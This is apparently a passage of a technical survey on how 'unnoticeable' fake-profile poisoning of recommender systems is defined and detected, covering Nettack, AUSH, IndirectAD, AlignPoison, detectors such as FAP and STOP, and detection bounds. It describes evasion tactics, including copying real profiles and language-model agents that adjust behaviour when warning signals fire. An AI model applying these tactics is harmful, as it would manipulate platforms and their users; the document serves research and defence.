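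Eigenvalues take account of pairs of films, but they can't distinguish real users from fake ones in this example. On the scale from −1 to 1, real users rate the two films (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the average products of their ratings form a matrix with 1 in every cell. Fake users rate them (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which gives the same matrix but with −1 in the two off-diagonal cells. Both matrices have eigenvalues 2 and 0, which show that each group follows one strong pattern but not that the patterns are opposite.

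Christakopoulou and Banerjee also calculated the eigenvalues of real and fake users mixed together. In this example, that calculation would reveal the difference if the groups were equally large, since both eigenvalues would be 1. With 64 fakes among 6,040 real users, they would be 1.98 and 0.02, which is easy to overlook.

Checking every pair of films would expose these fakes, but other fakes can pass that check. Suppose each real user rates either none or exactly two of three films, each fake user rates either one or all three, and all the combinations within each group are equally common. Then half the profiles in each group include any given film and a quarter include any given pair, yet no profile appears in both groups.

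Comparing complete profiles doesn't work either. The 6,040 users in MovieLens rated 166 films each on average, so hardly any two of them probably have the same profile. If we split these users into two random halves, the total variation distance between the two halves' profiles would be close to 1, although both halves are real. Researchers therefore need to compare combinations of items that are larger than single films but smaller than complete profiles, and they have to decide which combinations matter.

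### How graph researchers define an unnoticeable change

Researchers who study attacks on graphs have also had difficulty defining "unnoticeable". Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack, which changes edges and features to make a model assign a node to the wrong class. If the nodes are scientific articles, for example, each node's features might be a 0 or 1 for every word, showing whether the article contains it. Zügner and colleagues argue that an unnoticeable change is harder to define for a graph than for an image because an edge cannot change by a tiny amount and nobody can check a large graph by eye.

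Their first limit is a budget Δ on the total number of changed edges and features. They argue that this may not be enough, because some attacks need a large budget and the changed graph should still look realistic. They therefore added two conditions.

The first condition concerns degrees, the numbers of edges that nodes have. In many real networks these roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^−α, so most nodes have few edges and a small number have very many. The test works as follows:

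1. Estimate α for the original graph, for the changed graph and for the degrees of both graphs pooled together.
2. Calculate the log-likelihood l of each fit, which is higher when the power law describes the degrees better.
3. Calculate Λ = 2 · [l(original) + l(changed) − l(pooled)]. This is close to 0 if one power law describes both graphs as well as two separate ones do.
4. Accept the change only if Λ is below about 0.004.

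Statisticians usually conclude that two samples come from different distributions when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a Λ above 3.84. Zügner and colleagues use a much stricter critical p-value of 0.95, so two separate samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. A changed graph can pass because it keeps nearly all of the original's edges, so the test measures closeness to a particular original more than general realism.

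Limiting changes to the degree distribution is a poor way to make invented users look real. In an interaction matrix, a user's degree is the number of items in their profile, and an item's degree is the number of users who have rated it. A few dozen fake users with profiles of ordinary length would hardly change either distribution, whatever their profiles contained.

The second condition, on features, is more useful here because it concerns combinations. Zügner and colleagues give the example of two words that have never occurred in the same document. If an attacker puts both into one document, the overall count of each word hardly changes, but a reader would easily notice the combination. A proper statistical test would need a model of the joint distribution of all the features, which they consider intractable. They use a simpler rule. For a node with the set of features S, they calculate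 a score for each feature i that the attacker might add:

p(i | S) = (1/|S|) · Σ Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ over all j in S.

Eᵢⱼ is 1 if features i and j have occurred together in some node and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is the number of other features that have occurred with j. The attacker may add feature i only if its score exceeds half of the highest possible score.

In the five-film example, the films are the features. Ana has watched A and B. In other profiles, A occurs with B and C, so A's d is 2. B occurs with all four other films, so its d is 4.

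| Film to add to Ana's profile | Occurs with A | Occurs with B | Score | Allowed (above 0.1875) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Yes | ½ · (1/2 + 1/4) = 0.375 | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | ½ · (0 + 1/4) = 0.125 | No |
| E | No | Yes | ½ · (0 + 1/4) = 0.125 | No |

Unlike the cosine rule in the previous section, this condition uses only the data, so it doesn't change with the model under attack. It also compares the new film with the whole history instead of with a single film. But it checks each added film only against the original history, so an attacker may add two films that have never occurred together. The fake users who rate a film without its sequel would also pass, because they create no new combination. Zügner and colleagues consider removing features harmless for the same reason.

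Later papers on graphs have added other statistics. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) criticises earlier work for assuming that any attack with a small enough budget is unnoticeable, and proposes measuring degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar degree. The attack in *Structack* (2021) links pairs of nodes that each have few edges and that share few neighbours. This should disturb both the degrees and the clustering coefficients, which measure how many of a node's neighbours are linked to each other. *Structack* therefore counts the attack as unnoticeable only if both distributions pass a test. Nettack's original conditions remain in use, for example in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025).

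### A discriminator as the constraint

Instead of choosing the statistics by hand, a researcher can train a network, called a discriminator, to learn what distinguishes fake profiles from real ones. Christakopoulou and Banerjee did this in their first stage but dropped the discriminator before they adjusted the fake users. Lin and colleagues kept the discriminator while they trained their attack, AUSH.

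AUSH starts each fake profile from a real user's profile, the template, and copies some of its ratings as filler. A generator then adds ratings for the selected items, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the result from real profiles. Training rewards the generator for fooling the discriminator, for matching the template user's real ratings of the selected items, and for any side effects the attacker wants, such as reaching a particular group of customers. Lin and colleagues argue that templates preserve the variety of real users, since a fake profile based on someone with unusual tastes will show unusual tastes too.

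*Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) presents Leg-UP, an attack that combines templates with a discriminator. Its generator produces whole-number ratings directly, which avoids the losses from rounding at the end.

A discriminator can in principle learn any combination of items, so it would easily detect the fakes who rate only one of two films. But it doesn't set a limit as ε does. Fooling the discriminator is one of several terms in the training loss, so training can produce a generator that does worse on that term but makes a stronger attack. A larger or longer-trained discriminator might also distinguish real from fake profiles that a weak one could not. A discriminator that classifies one profile at a time will also miss patterns across the group, such as all of AUSH's fake users having rated the same selected items.

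### An anomaly score as the constraint

The most recent of these attacks has a constraint that looks most like the norm ball for images. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, use language-model agents to operate a group of fake accounts together. Their formal problem is to put the target item in as many real users' top-K lists as possible, subject to

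S(R̃; R) ≤ ε.

R is the matrix of real interactions, R̃ contains the fake profiles, and S measures how anomalous the fakes are relative to the real users. S replaces the norm, and ε replaces the radius of the ball.

The inequality doesn't fix a particular S. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues use a set of warning signals that lead the agents to slow down, pause or change their behaviour. One of them scores a whole profile:

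φ = min(1, 0.4e + 0.3h + 0.3o).

Here e is the share of the profile's ratings near either end of the scale, h is 1 if the profile rates the target item highly and 0 otherwise, and o is the share of its items that at least two other fake users have also rated. If a tenth of a profile's ratings are extreme, it rates the target highly, and at least two other fake users have rated half of its items, φ is 0.04 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.49.

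None of these three terms refers to the real users, although the formal constraint is about them. If real ratings followed the normal distribution that Lam and Riedl used, almost a quarter would be ones or fives. A fake profile with no extreme ratings gets the best possible value for e, but it is less typical than one with the usual share. Another signal does compare an account's rating with the item's usual rating, and raises the account's risk score when they differ by more than one star. All of this assumes ratings on a scale, but the formal problem has only clicks, which cannot be extreme.

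Other signals record how the service reacts, such as whether it has started to ignore the fake accounts' actions. These measure whether the service seems to have noticed the attack so far, not whether the profiles look real. As a result, readers can't state the size of the attack the way they can state the size of a change to a picture as 8/255. Nguyen and colleagues also give every attack in a comparison the same number of fake users, so the older limit by count still applies.

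The table applies the four forms of constraint to the fake users who rate a film or its sequel but never both.

| Form of constraint | Example | Condition | Would it exclude these fakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard count | Attack size and profile size in Lin and colleagues | At most a set number of users, and of ratings for each | No |
| Matching statistics | Christakopoulou and Banerjee | Average distance per film close to 0 | No |
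| Trained discriminator | The adversarial training in Lin and colleagues | A network can't tell fake profiles from real ones | Yes, if the network learns that real users rate both or neither |
| Anomaly score | Nguyen and colleagues | Score at most ε | Only if the score covers combinations of items, which φ does not |

Copying real profiles satisfies most of these constraints. Suppose an attacker who can see the ratings copies the profiles of 60 randomly chosen users and adds the promoted film to each. The counts are modest, and every other film gets about the right share of ratings. The combinations of films are real because real people chose them, so the promoted film is the only evidence available to a discriminator that examines one profile at a time. The term o in φ compares fake users only with each other, so it wouldn't detect that each one duplicates a real user's ratings. Searching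 the whole matrix for pairs of accounts with 166 identical ratings would immediately reveal all 60.

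## Can unnoticeable be defined as passing a detector?

The constraints in the previous sections try to describe in advance what ordinary data looks like. Wang and colleagues instead count false data as invisible if the service's defences don't flag it. This definition suits a recommender system, where software normally examines the data and people rarely do. But services use different detectors, and every detector needs a threshold. An attack may pass because its data is hard to tell from genuine data, or because the detector is poor.

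### What detectors examine

The oldest detectors calculate a few statistics for each profile. A well-known one is the rating deviation from mean agreement:

RDMA = (1/n) · Σ |r − m| / t.

The sum runs over the n items the user has rated. For each item, r is the user's rating, m is the average rating and t is the number of ratings. Dividing by t gives more weight to disagreement about items that few people have rated, which attackers often promote. In this invented example, the attacker is promoting film T.

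| | Film P | Film Q | Film R | Film T | RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 10 | |
| Average rating | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 | |
| Genuine user | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.0015 |
| Fake user | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.075 |

The fake user's ratings for P, Q and R are closer to the averages than the genuine user's, but the five stars for T make the fake user's RDMA about 50 times as high as the genuine user's. A genuine fan of T would score just as highly. An attacker could bring the score down to about 0.003 by adding 96 more ratings close to the averages.

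Other statistics measure how closely a profile resembles its nearest neighbours, since fake users generated by the same program tend to be alike. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Yang, 2015) combines twelve statistics about a user's ratings with eight about the user's choice of items, such as the share of popular ones. A model predicts the item statistics from the rating statistics, and the method treats a profile as suspicious if the prediction is far off. Bandwagon attackers, for example, give top ratings to every popular item they include, which real users rarely do.

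Principal component analysis (PCA) detects similarity across the whole group by finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) describes a version that gives each user three numbers, one for each of the three strongest patterns. Rule-built fakes resemble each other but share little with real tastes, so their numbers lie near zero. The method flags the users closest to zero, and Shams and Leith set it to flag 10% of users. If ten fakes joined the 943 real users of the smallest MovieLens dataset, it would flag 95 accounts, at least 85 of them genuine.

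*Catch the Black Sheep* (2015) introduced fraudulent action propagation (FAP), which spreads suspicion from a few suspected accounts, called seeds, through the graph that links users to the items they rated. In a simplified version, each item's score is the average score of the users who rated it, and each user's new score is the average over their items. Suppose the only seed is a known fake that rated items P and T, and it starts with a score of 1 while everyone else starts at 0. Three genuine users also rated P, so P scores 1/4. Only one other account rated T, so T scores 1/2. If that account's other item scores 0, the account scores 0.25, twice as much as a genuine user who rated P and one unsuspicious item. The process then repeats. If the seed is actually an innocent person, suspicion spreads just as readily to people with similar tastes.

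Graph neural networks also use these connections, but they learn how to combine them. *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, by Feng, Yang and colleagues, compares detectors including GAD, which describes each user or item by the number, average and standard deviation of its ratings. GAD then updates each description with those of that user's or item's neighbours in the graph.

Shams and Leith describe detectors that watch items instead of users, following an item's ratings over time and looking for sudden changes. These detectors assume that the attacker adds all the profiles within a short period, and their results depend on the length of the interval. One was tested only on items with at least 500 ratings.

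Their own method checks new ratings in blocks because a single fake rating has almost no effect. For example, if 100 ratings average 3 stars, one more rating of 5 raises the average to 3.02, but ten raise it to 3.18. The method recalculates the item's embedding after each block and discards the block if the item has moved more than 0.07 further from a randomly chosen group of users. Taken literally, this rule would miss an attack that moves the item closer to that group. The method also can't protect new items, because it first needs 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each group of users.

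### Moves and replies

Attackers and defenders have repeatedly adapted to each other. Classifiers based on profile statistics caught the fake profiles that early attacks built from rules but, according to Yang, did badly when the attack or the profiles were small. Some also mistook genuine users for fakes. *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (2007) criticised existing detectors for having low precision and needing a lot of training data. It proposed two statistical methods, one of them PCA, that use the similarity between fake profiles and need no labelled examples.

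Cheng and Hurley responded at the 2009 ACM RecSys conference with *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, which describes an attack whose profiles have little in common with each other. These profiles still influenced the recommender and were easy to disguise against PCA. The attacks researchers had previously tested used highly similar profiles, but an effective attack did not need that similarity.

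At the same conference, Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009) treated the problem as statistical testing in *Statistical attack detection*. They showed that ordinary statistical techniques readily detect the standard attacks. They also found that an attacker can create effective profiles that every detection strategy proposed until then, including PCA, would miss, but that a carefully designed statistical detector catches these too. They criticised earlier work for paying too little attention to how effective an attack can be while its profiles keep the statistics of genuine ones. They closed by asking whether effective profiles can be statistically identical to genuine ones.

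Researchers later designed detectors to depend less on a particular attack. *Catch the Black Sheep* presented FAP as working without knowledge of the attacker's strategy, while earlier algorithms usually dealt with one specific kind of attack. Meanwhile, attackers found simple ways to disguise fake users. For instance, many detectors assume that a fake user gives the promoted item the highest possible rating, so an attacker can evade them by giving it four stars instead of five.

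Papers on attacks that generate profiles with neural networks then used FAP to test how stealthy those attacks were. According to *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), Lin and colleagues used it for AUSH, and two later attack papers did the same. The result can depend heavily on the set-up. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, FAP found every AUSH profile on all three datasets when the fakes made up 0.35% or 1% of users, but only 56–58% of them when the fakes made up 1.65%. More fakes should be easier to find, so the rule that decides how many accounts to flag probably stopped too early.

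### The limit for any detector

Total variation distance answers part of the question that Hurley, Cheng and Zhang asked, because it measures how far two distributions are from being statistically identical. Let P be the distribution of genuine profiles and Q the distribution of fake ones. A detector that judges one profile at a time divides all possible profiles into those it flags and those it doesn't. The false positive rate is the probability that P gives to the flagged set, and the true positive rate is the probability that Q gives to it. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability for any set, so

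true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

The invented film from the previous section, for which the total variation distance was 0.13, illustrates this.

| Accounts the detector flags | True positive rate | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Those that rated the film | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Those that gave it five stars | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
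| Those that gave it four or five stars | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

No rule based on this film alone, however complicated, can do better than 0.13. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a random mixture of rules only averages their differences.

The inequality suggests a definition of "unnoticeable" that does not depend on a particular detector. Fake profiles would be unnoticeable if their distribution lies within a distance δ of the distribution of genuine profiles. If δ is 0.04, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 5% of the fakes. Here δ would play the role that ε plays for images, and the limit would also hold for any better detector developed later.

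Nobody can check this condition for real profiles, because genuine profiles vary so much that two random halves of the MovieLens users would look almost completely different, as the previous section explained. A detector can give a lower bound on the distance, but not an upper bound. If it catches 40% of fakes at a 1% false positive rate on a large enough sample, the distance must be at least about 0.39. If it catches only 1% at the same false positive rate, the distance may still be close to 1, because another detector may do far better.

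The bound also applies only to the data that P and Q describe. A profile may list only items and ratings, while the service also records when the ratings arrived, which device sent them and whether the account ever paid for anything. Adding this information can increase the distance between P and Q but never decrease it. A detector could still catch sixty accounts whose viewing histories are indistinguishable from real ones if they all registered from the same address within an hour.

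### Groups are easier to detect than individuals

A detector that tests accounts together can do much better than one that tests them separately. Suppose a service has only the ratings of the invented film and wants a false positive rate of 1%. If it tests accounts separately, its best option is to flag one in five of the accounts that gave the film five stars, which catches 3% of the fakes.

Suppose the service tests a group of 60 accounts, which are either all genuine or all fake. On average, about 7 would have given the film four or five stars if they were genuine and 15 if they were fake. If the service flags the group when at least 14 accounts did so, it wrongly flags about 1% of genuine groups and catches 67% of fake ones. With 200 accounts and a suitable threshold, it would catch about 99%. Each fake profile is as close to the genuine distribution as before, but testing more accounts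 together makes the difference easier to detect.

These figures assume that the attacker creates each profile independently. If n independent profiles each lie within a distance δ of the genuine distribution, the distance for the whole group is at most n · δ. With three fakes and a δ of 0.13, the limit is 0.39, so the service still has a fairly poor chance of detecting them.

If the fake profiles are not independent, a limit on each profile does not guarantee that the group is hard to detect. Suppose an attacker picks one real profile at random and copies it into all 60 accounts. On its own, each account has the same distribution as a genuine user, so no detector that judges accounts separately can beat chance. But anyone who compared the accounts would see 60 identical histories. A definition of "unnoticeable" for injected users therefore has to cover the whole set of fakes.

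The fakes also usually have one thing in common, which is that they all interact with the item the attacker is promoting. If that item normally gets 1,000 clicks a week, with ordinary random variation, a test with a 1% false positive rate would detect 20 extra clicks less than 5% of the time. If it normally gets three clicks a week, the same 20 would be an extreme outlier. But a sudden rise may be genuine, as with the fifty readers who discovered a book on the same day, so even an extreme outlier only shows that something unusual happened.

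The service can't test every set of 60 accounts among a million, so it tests candidate groups, such as the accounts that rated the same item in the same week. FAP and the graph-based detectors similarly narrow the search by following links between accounts. An attacker who spreads the accounts over several months or several target items makes the group harder to find.

### AlignPoison and its two detectors

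AlignPoison shows how much the choice of detector matters. It attacks generative recommenders, which give each item a short code and generate the next item's code piece by piece, as a language model writes a sentence. Each fake history contains at most two ordinary items, followed by a very popular item (the trigger) and then the obscure item the attacker wants to promote. The recommender learns to suggest the obscure item to people who have just interacted with the popular one.

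When 0.5% of the histories were fake, the promoted item's hit ratio in the top ten rose by 36.7 percentage points for industrial products on Amazon, 21.5 points for office products and 23.2 points for short videos. These increases were measured on histories that ended with the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues ran FAP on the three datasets with two attack sizes and two ways of drawing the graph. They set the threshold so that FAP flagged 1% of genuine users. It flagged between 0.0% and 1.2% of fake users, averaging 0.4% over the twelve tests. Choosing accounts at random would have flagged about 1%, so FAP was no better than chance and usually slightly worse.

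This result is less informative than it looks. Zhang and colleagues started FAP from five users selected by activity, profile size and the rarity of their items, without using the labels that mark fake users. They don't report whether any of the five was fake. If none was, FAP spread suspicion from genuine users, and we wouldn't expect it to find the fake ones. They also don't report how FAP did against a cruder attack, so we don't know whether their version could have detected one. Feng and colleagues started FAP from ten users, and its detection rate in their tests ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the attack and the data.

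The second test does include such a comparison. Zhang and colleagues took the recommender's internal representation of each history and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the genuine ones, which is the distance from their average, adjusted for how widely they vary in each direction. They summarised the results with the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| | Office products | Industrial products | Short videos |
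|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon attack, AUC | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| AlignPoison, AUC | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| AlignPoison, smallest distance consistent with the AUC | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The last row follows from the bound. If the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most δ at every threshold, the AUC can be at most 1 − (1 − δ)²/2, so an AUC of 0.71 requires a δ of at least 0.24. These limits are approximate because the AUCs are estimated from samples, but they show that AlignPoison's histories differ measurably from genuine ones, although far less than the bandwagon histories do.

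The representations also included the ordinary items and the trigger but not the promoted item. The detector therefore had no access to the most suspicious feature of each fake history, a very popular item followed by one that hardly anyone chooses.

Counting how often each item appears might also reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues checked that the triggers were already common, with roughly 300 to 500 appearances each in the video data, so the fake histories barely change their frequency. But the promoted videos appeared only one to five times each. If the 0.5% refers to the 37,842 training interactions, about 190 fake histories promote 20 videos, adding nine or ten appearances to each. Each promoted video's count would then at least double, which a detector could find by comparing counts before and after the attack.

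### A detector for well-concealed attacks

Feng and colleagues designed their detector, STOP, specifically for small attacks whose profiles resemble genuine ones. It works in four steps:

1. Describe each user by activity, average rating, ratings of popular and unpopular items, and deviation from how others rated the same items. Link two users if they have rated at least ten items in common.
2. Discard users who seem unlikely to be associated with an attack, so that the few fakes make up a larger share of the rest.
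3. Remove links that look like coincidences, and separate long-term links from short-term ones that may reflect an attack on a particular item.
4. Place the remaining users in a space where the normal ones should lie between two concentric spheres. Flag anyone outside the larger sphere or inside the smaller one.

The smaller sphere is meant to catch fakes that are too close to the typical user. Data can also be suspicious because it is too ordinary, as we saw with perplexity and extreme ratings.

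STOP was tested on MovieLens, the film site FilmTrust and Douban, a Chinese review site, against seven kinds of attack, including AUSH and Leg-UP. On MovieLens, the attacker had 20, 60 or 100 fake users with 20 to 50 ratings each. STOP found every fake user in 114 of 126 settings and never flagged more than 1% of genuine users. CNN-BAG, a neural network detector, also usually found every fake user, but it flagged up to 12.5% of genuine users.

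These figures may be too optimistic for a real service, because Feng and colleagues chose STOP's thresholds using data in which they knew which accounts were fake. In a MovieLens test with a few fakes, STOP found about 83% of them when the threshold for separating short-term links was 0.45 or lower, and none when it was above 0.5. They set it to 0.5. A service would have to choose the threshold without knowing which accounts were fake, or whether any were.

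STOP can also miss attacks that use very few fakes. On FilmTrust, it found on average 71% of the fakes in one attack that used only six. On Douban, when each attack used three fakes, it found all of them in AUSH and Leg-UP but none in the other four attacks. It also missed one of those four when the attack used six fakes. This fits the theory, since a smaller group leaves less evidence.

Feng and colleagues argue that such tiny attacks do little harm because the recommender's hit ratio in the top 50 hardly fell. It was 0.788 without an attack and between 0.779 and 0.789 with three fakes, in the three attacks that escaped detection and were measured on the same scale. But this hit ratio presumably measures accuracy, since a randomly chosen target item would be very unlikely to reach 0.788 on clean data. The promoted item could have risen considerably with little effect on accuracy, as it did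 under VirusCascade.

### Looking for attackers in real data

Feng and colleagues also ran STOP on a million ratings from each of four datasets in which nobody knows which users are fake: Amazon books, Amazon films and television, Dianping (a Chinese review site for restaurants) and the online shop JD. STOP flagged 10 users in the Dianping data and 11 in each of the others.

These numbers are surprisingly similar, given that the datasets contain between 165,531 and 512,268 users. In total, STOP flagged 43 of about 1.07 million users. Either very few users were attackers, or the cut-off determined the number flagged more than the data did.

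The evidence against the flagged users is mostly circumstantial. Feng and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of the users' reviews and checked whether it contradicted the star ratings. One user gave five stars to 14 of 22 books, mostly with brief praise, and gave one book a low rating, commenting "Wish for a better ending". Feng and colleagues consider this abnormal and a possible attack on that book, but the user could just as easily be an ordinary reader who disliked the ending. A JD customer who wrote "Sure" six times in one review and padded others with punctuation looks more suspicious, but may only have wanted to make the reviews longer.

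Feng and colleagues acknowledge that promotions and gift cards could explain some of these signs, and that a final judgement needs the platform's logs. They also question the usual assumption that the original research data contains no fakes. If MovieLens already contains some fakes, researchers will count a detector's correct flags on them as false positives.

### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

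Real services have far more genuine users than fake ones, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag mostly genuine users. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 genuine users and 500 fake ones, and its detector has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 250 fake users and 10,000 genuine ones, so only 2.4% of the flagged accounts are fake. At five minutes per account, checking them all would take an employee about 850 hours.

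The table shows the same calculation for other false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Genuine users flagged | Fakes flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 250 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 250 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
| 0.025% | 250 | 250 | 50% |

At FAP's highest rate in the AlignPoison test, 1.2%, the service would find 6 fakes among 10,006 flagged accounts, compared with 5 if it picked the same number of accounts at random.

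Small experiments can't show whether a detector is accurate enough for a platform with a million users. Even if STOP flagged none of the 5,950 genuine MovieLens users, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.05%, which would mean 500 false alarms among a million users. Testing items instead of accounts can also produce many false alarms. A shop that tests 50,000 items every week at a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about 500 of them each week.

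How much this matters depends on what the service does next. Closing 10,000 genuine accounts would be a serious mistake, while giving their latest ratings slightly less weight might be acceptable. Shams and Leith's method takes a mild approach, excluding suspicious ratings from training but still making recommendations to the accounts that gave them.

Base rates also weaken the link between passing a detector and escaping notice in practice. If a detector flags half of an attacker's accounts but the service lacks the resources to investigate, the attack may still succeed. Conversely, a competitor's complaint may lead a service to examine one item closely and find an attack that its routine software missed.

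### What "undetected" can mean

To use a detector as a constraint, a researcher replaces the norm ball with the set of all fake data that the detector scores below its threshold. The threshold works similarly to ε, but its value means nothing on its own. The constraint permits every attack if the detector flags nobody, and no attack if it flags everyone, in which case every recommender would look perfectly robust. The false positive rate makes the threshold interpretable because it is the share of genuine data that the constraint would also exclude.

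A claim that an attack is undetected therefore needs to state at least the detector, its threshold and the information it had. For example, a researcher could report that 60 fakes passed FAP at a false positive rate of 1%, when FAP started from ten known fakes and received the ratings but not their times. The claim also needs to state the number of fakes, since a detector that would catch 60 may miss three. It should include a result for a cruder attack as well, to show that the detector works at all.

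Different observers have different information. A user can judge whether her own history contains a film she never watched, but she can't see a group of fake accounts. Another seller may notice an item's sudden rise without knowing which accounts caused it. The service has the profiles, timestamps and device records, and it can search old data again when it gets a better detector. An attack that passes today may therefore be detected next year, though it may already have increased the product's sales by then. A researcher with a public dataset has only the ratings, so a test on such data gives stronger evidence when it detects an attack than when it doesn't.

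## How should attacks under these constraints be compared?

Success rates from different attacks can't be compared directly when the test conditions differ. VirusCascade, the attack that rewrites product descriptions, put its item in the top 20 for an average of 38.4% of users. IndirectAD, an attack that uses fake accounts, did so for 1.14% on a set of Amazon book data. But VirusCascade added fake users equal to 5% of the real ones, while IndirectAD added 0.1%. VirusCascade's item was also ranked among only about 100 candidates, so a random order would have put it in the top 20 for about 20% of users. IndirectAD's item was ranked among 20,679 books, so a random order would have put it there for only about 0.1%. Compared with chance, VirusCascade roughly doubled its item's exposure and IndirectAD multiplied it by 12.

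Chance is a crude baseline, because a trained recommender may hardly ever show an obscure item. But a success rate clearly means little without the conditions that produced it, and the most important of these is the constraint on the attacker. Xie and colleagues write the usual limits on attack size and profile size as follows:

|Uᶠ| ≤ δ · |Uʳ| and ‖Rᶠ[u]‖₀ ≤ N.

Uᶠ and Uʳ are the sets of fake and real users, and Rᶠ[u] is the profile of fake user u. The two limits are δ, the largest permitted ratio of fake to real users, and N, the largest permitted profile size, and neither is defined in terms of detection.

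The attacker's knowledge matters too, because fake profiles tend to work best on the model used to design them. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests on MovieLens, an existing attack raised the hit ratio of its target films by 32% on the model used to design the profiles and by 16–22% on three others. Reporting only the 32% assumes that the attacker knows which model the service uses.

### What IndirectAD achieved with very few accounts

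In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce the number of accounts an attacker needs. They say earlier attacks typically had to control more than 1% of a service's users, or more than 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. On that platform, 0.1% would be 1,000 accounts and 0.05% would be 500.

Like AlignPoison, their attack uses a trigger, an item that is easier to promote than the target item. The fake profiles contain both items, so the recommender learns to associate them and the target item benefits from the trigger's appeal. The table shows the share of targeted users who had the target item in their top 20. The recommender is WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for clicks. The older attack is from *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*.

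| Data | Stated share of fakes | Fake accounts | No attack | Older attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon books | 0.05% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Amazon art supplies | 0.1% | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Amazon art supplies | 0.05% | 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Steam games | 0.1% | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| Steam games | 0.05% | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
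| MovieLens 1M | 0.1% | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.05% | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

IndirectAD did better than the older attack in every row, but some of the percentages represent very few users. All the hit ratios for books are multiples of 0.0952%, which suggests that Mao and colleagues counted about 1,050 users. If so, 1.14% is 12 people and 0.38% is four. These users also had similar tastes, which makes it easier to find a trigger that appeals to them all. When the attacker targeted randomly chosen users instead, the hit ratio was 0.40% with ten fake users and 0.01% with five.

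On MovieLens, the attacker had either three fake accounts or one. The no-attack results in the two MovieLens rows differ by 0.47 percentage points, although the number of fake accounts cannot affect them. This difference is larger than the apparent 0.38-point gain from the single fake account, so that gain may be ordinary variation between runs. The effect of three accounts, 1.16 points, is larger than this variation.

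Giving the number of fake accounts avoids confusion about what a percentage refers to. Mao and colleagues calculated the number of fakes from the half of the data that the attacker could see, but say they trained the attacked recommender on all of it. Ten fake accounts are therefore about 0.05% of the 21,965 users in the book data, not 0.1%, so the attack was even smaller than it appears.

An experiment with five fake accounts does not show what 500 would do on a platform with a million users. Extrapolating from one to the other assumes that the effect depends only on the share of accounts that are fake. Mao and colleagues accept that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms.

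### Few changes can still be conspicuous

Mao and colleagues also say that a small budget of fake accounts does not by itself make an attack stealthy. In the original form of IndirectAD, every fake profile contains the same two items. On a platform with a million users, 500 accounts that have all bought the same unlikely pair could be easier to find than 10,000 accounts with nothing unusual in common.

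IndirectAD was first tested against FAP, the detector that spreads suspicion from a few seed accounts. The AUC was never above 0.22, which is much worse than guessing. FAP ranked a random fake as less suspicious than a random genuine user at least 78% of the time. Its scores are still informative, because reversing them would give an AUC of at least 0.78. By the bound from the previous section, this implies that the distance between the fake and genuine profiles is at least about 0.34. A service wouldn't know in advance to reverse the scores, but it could find out by testing FAP on fake accounts it creates.

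Their other detector looks for traces of the attack itself. It scores each pair of items by how often they occur together in the whole dataset, then gives each profile the average score of its pairs. Mao and colleagues also tested relaxed versions of IndirectAD, in which only some of the fake profiles contain both the trigger and the target. The table shows the results for the book data with WRMF and randomly chosen users.

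| | HR@20, 10 fakes | AUC, 10 fakes | HR@20, 5 fakes | AUC, 5 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack | 0.31% | 0.60 | 0.15% | 0.55 |
| IndirectAD, both items in every fake profile | 0.74% | 0.72 | 0.19% | 0.67 |
| Both items in 70% | 0.55% | 0.67 | 0.27% | 0.56 |
| Both items in 50% | 0.61% | 0.72 | 0.20% | 0.59 |
| Both items in 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 | 0.20% | 0.59 |

With ten fake accounts, the original IndirectAD reached more than twice as many users as the older attack, but it was also easier to detect. The 30% version is the fairest comparison because its detection AUC is almost the same as the older attack's. Most of the advantage disappears in that comparison. The 30% version had a hit ratio of 0.40% against the older attack's 0.31%, and this gap is smaller than the 0.11-point standard deviation of its own results.

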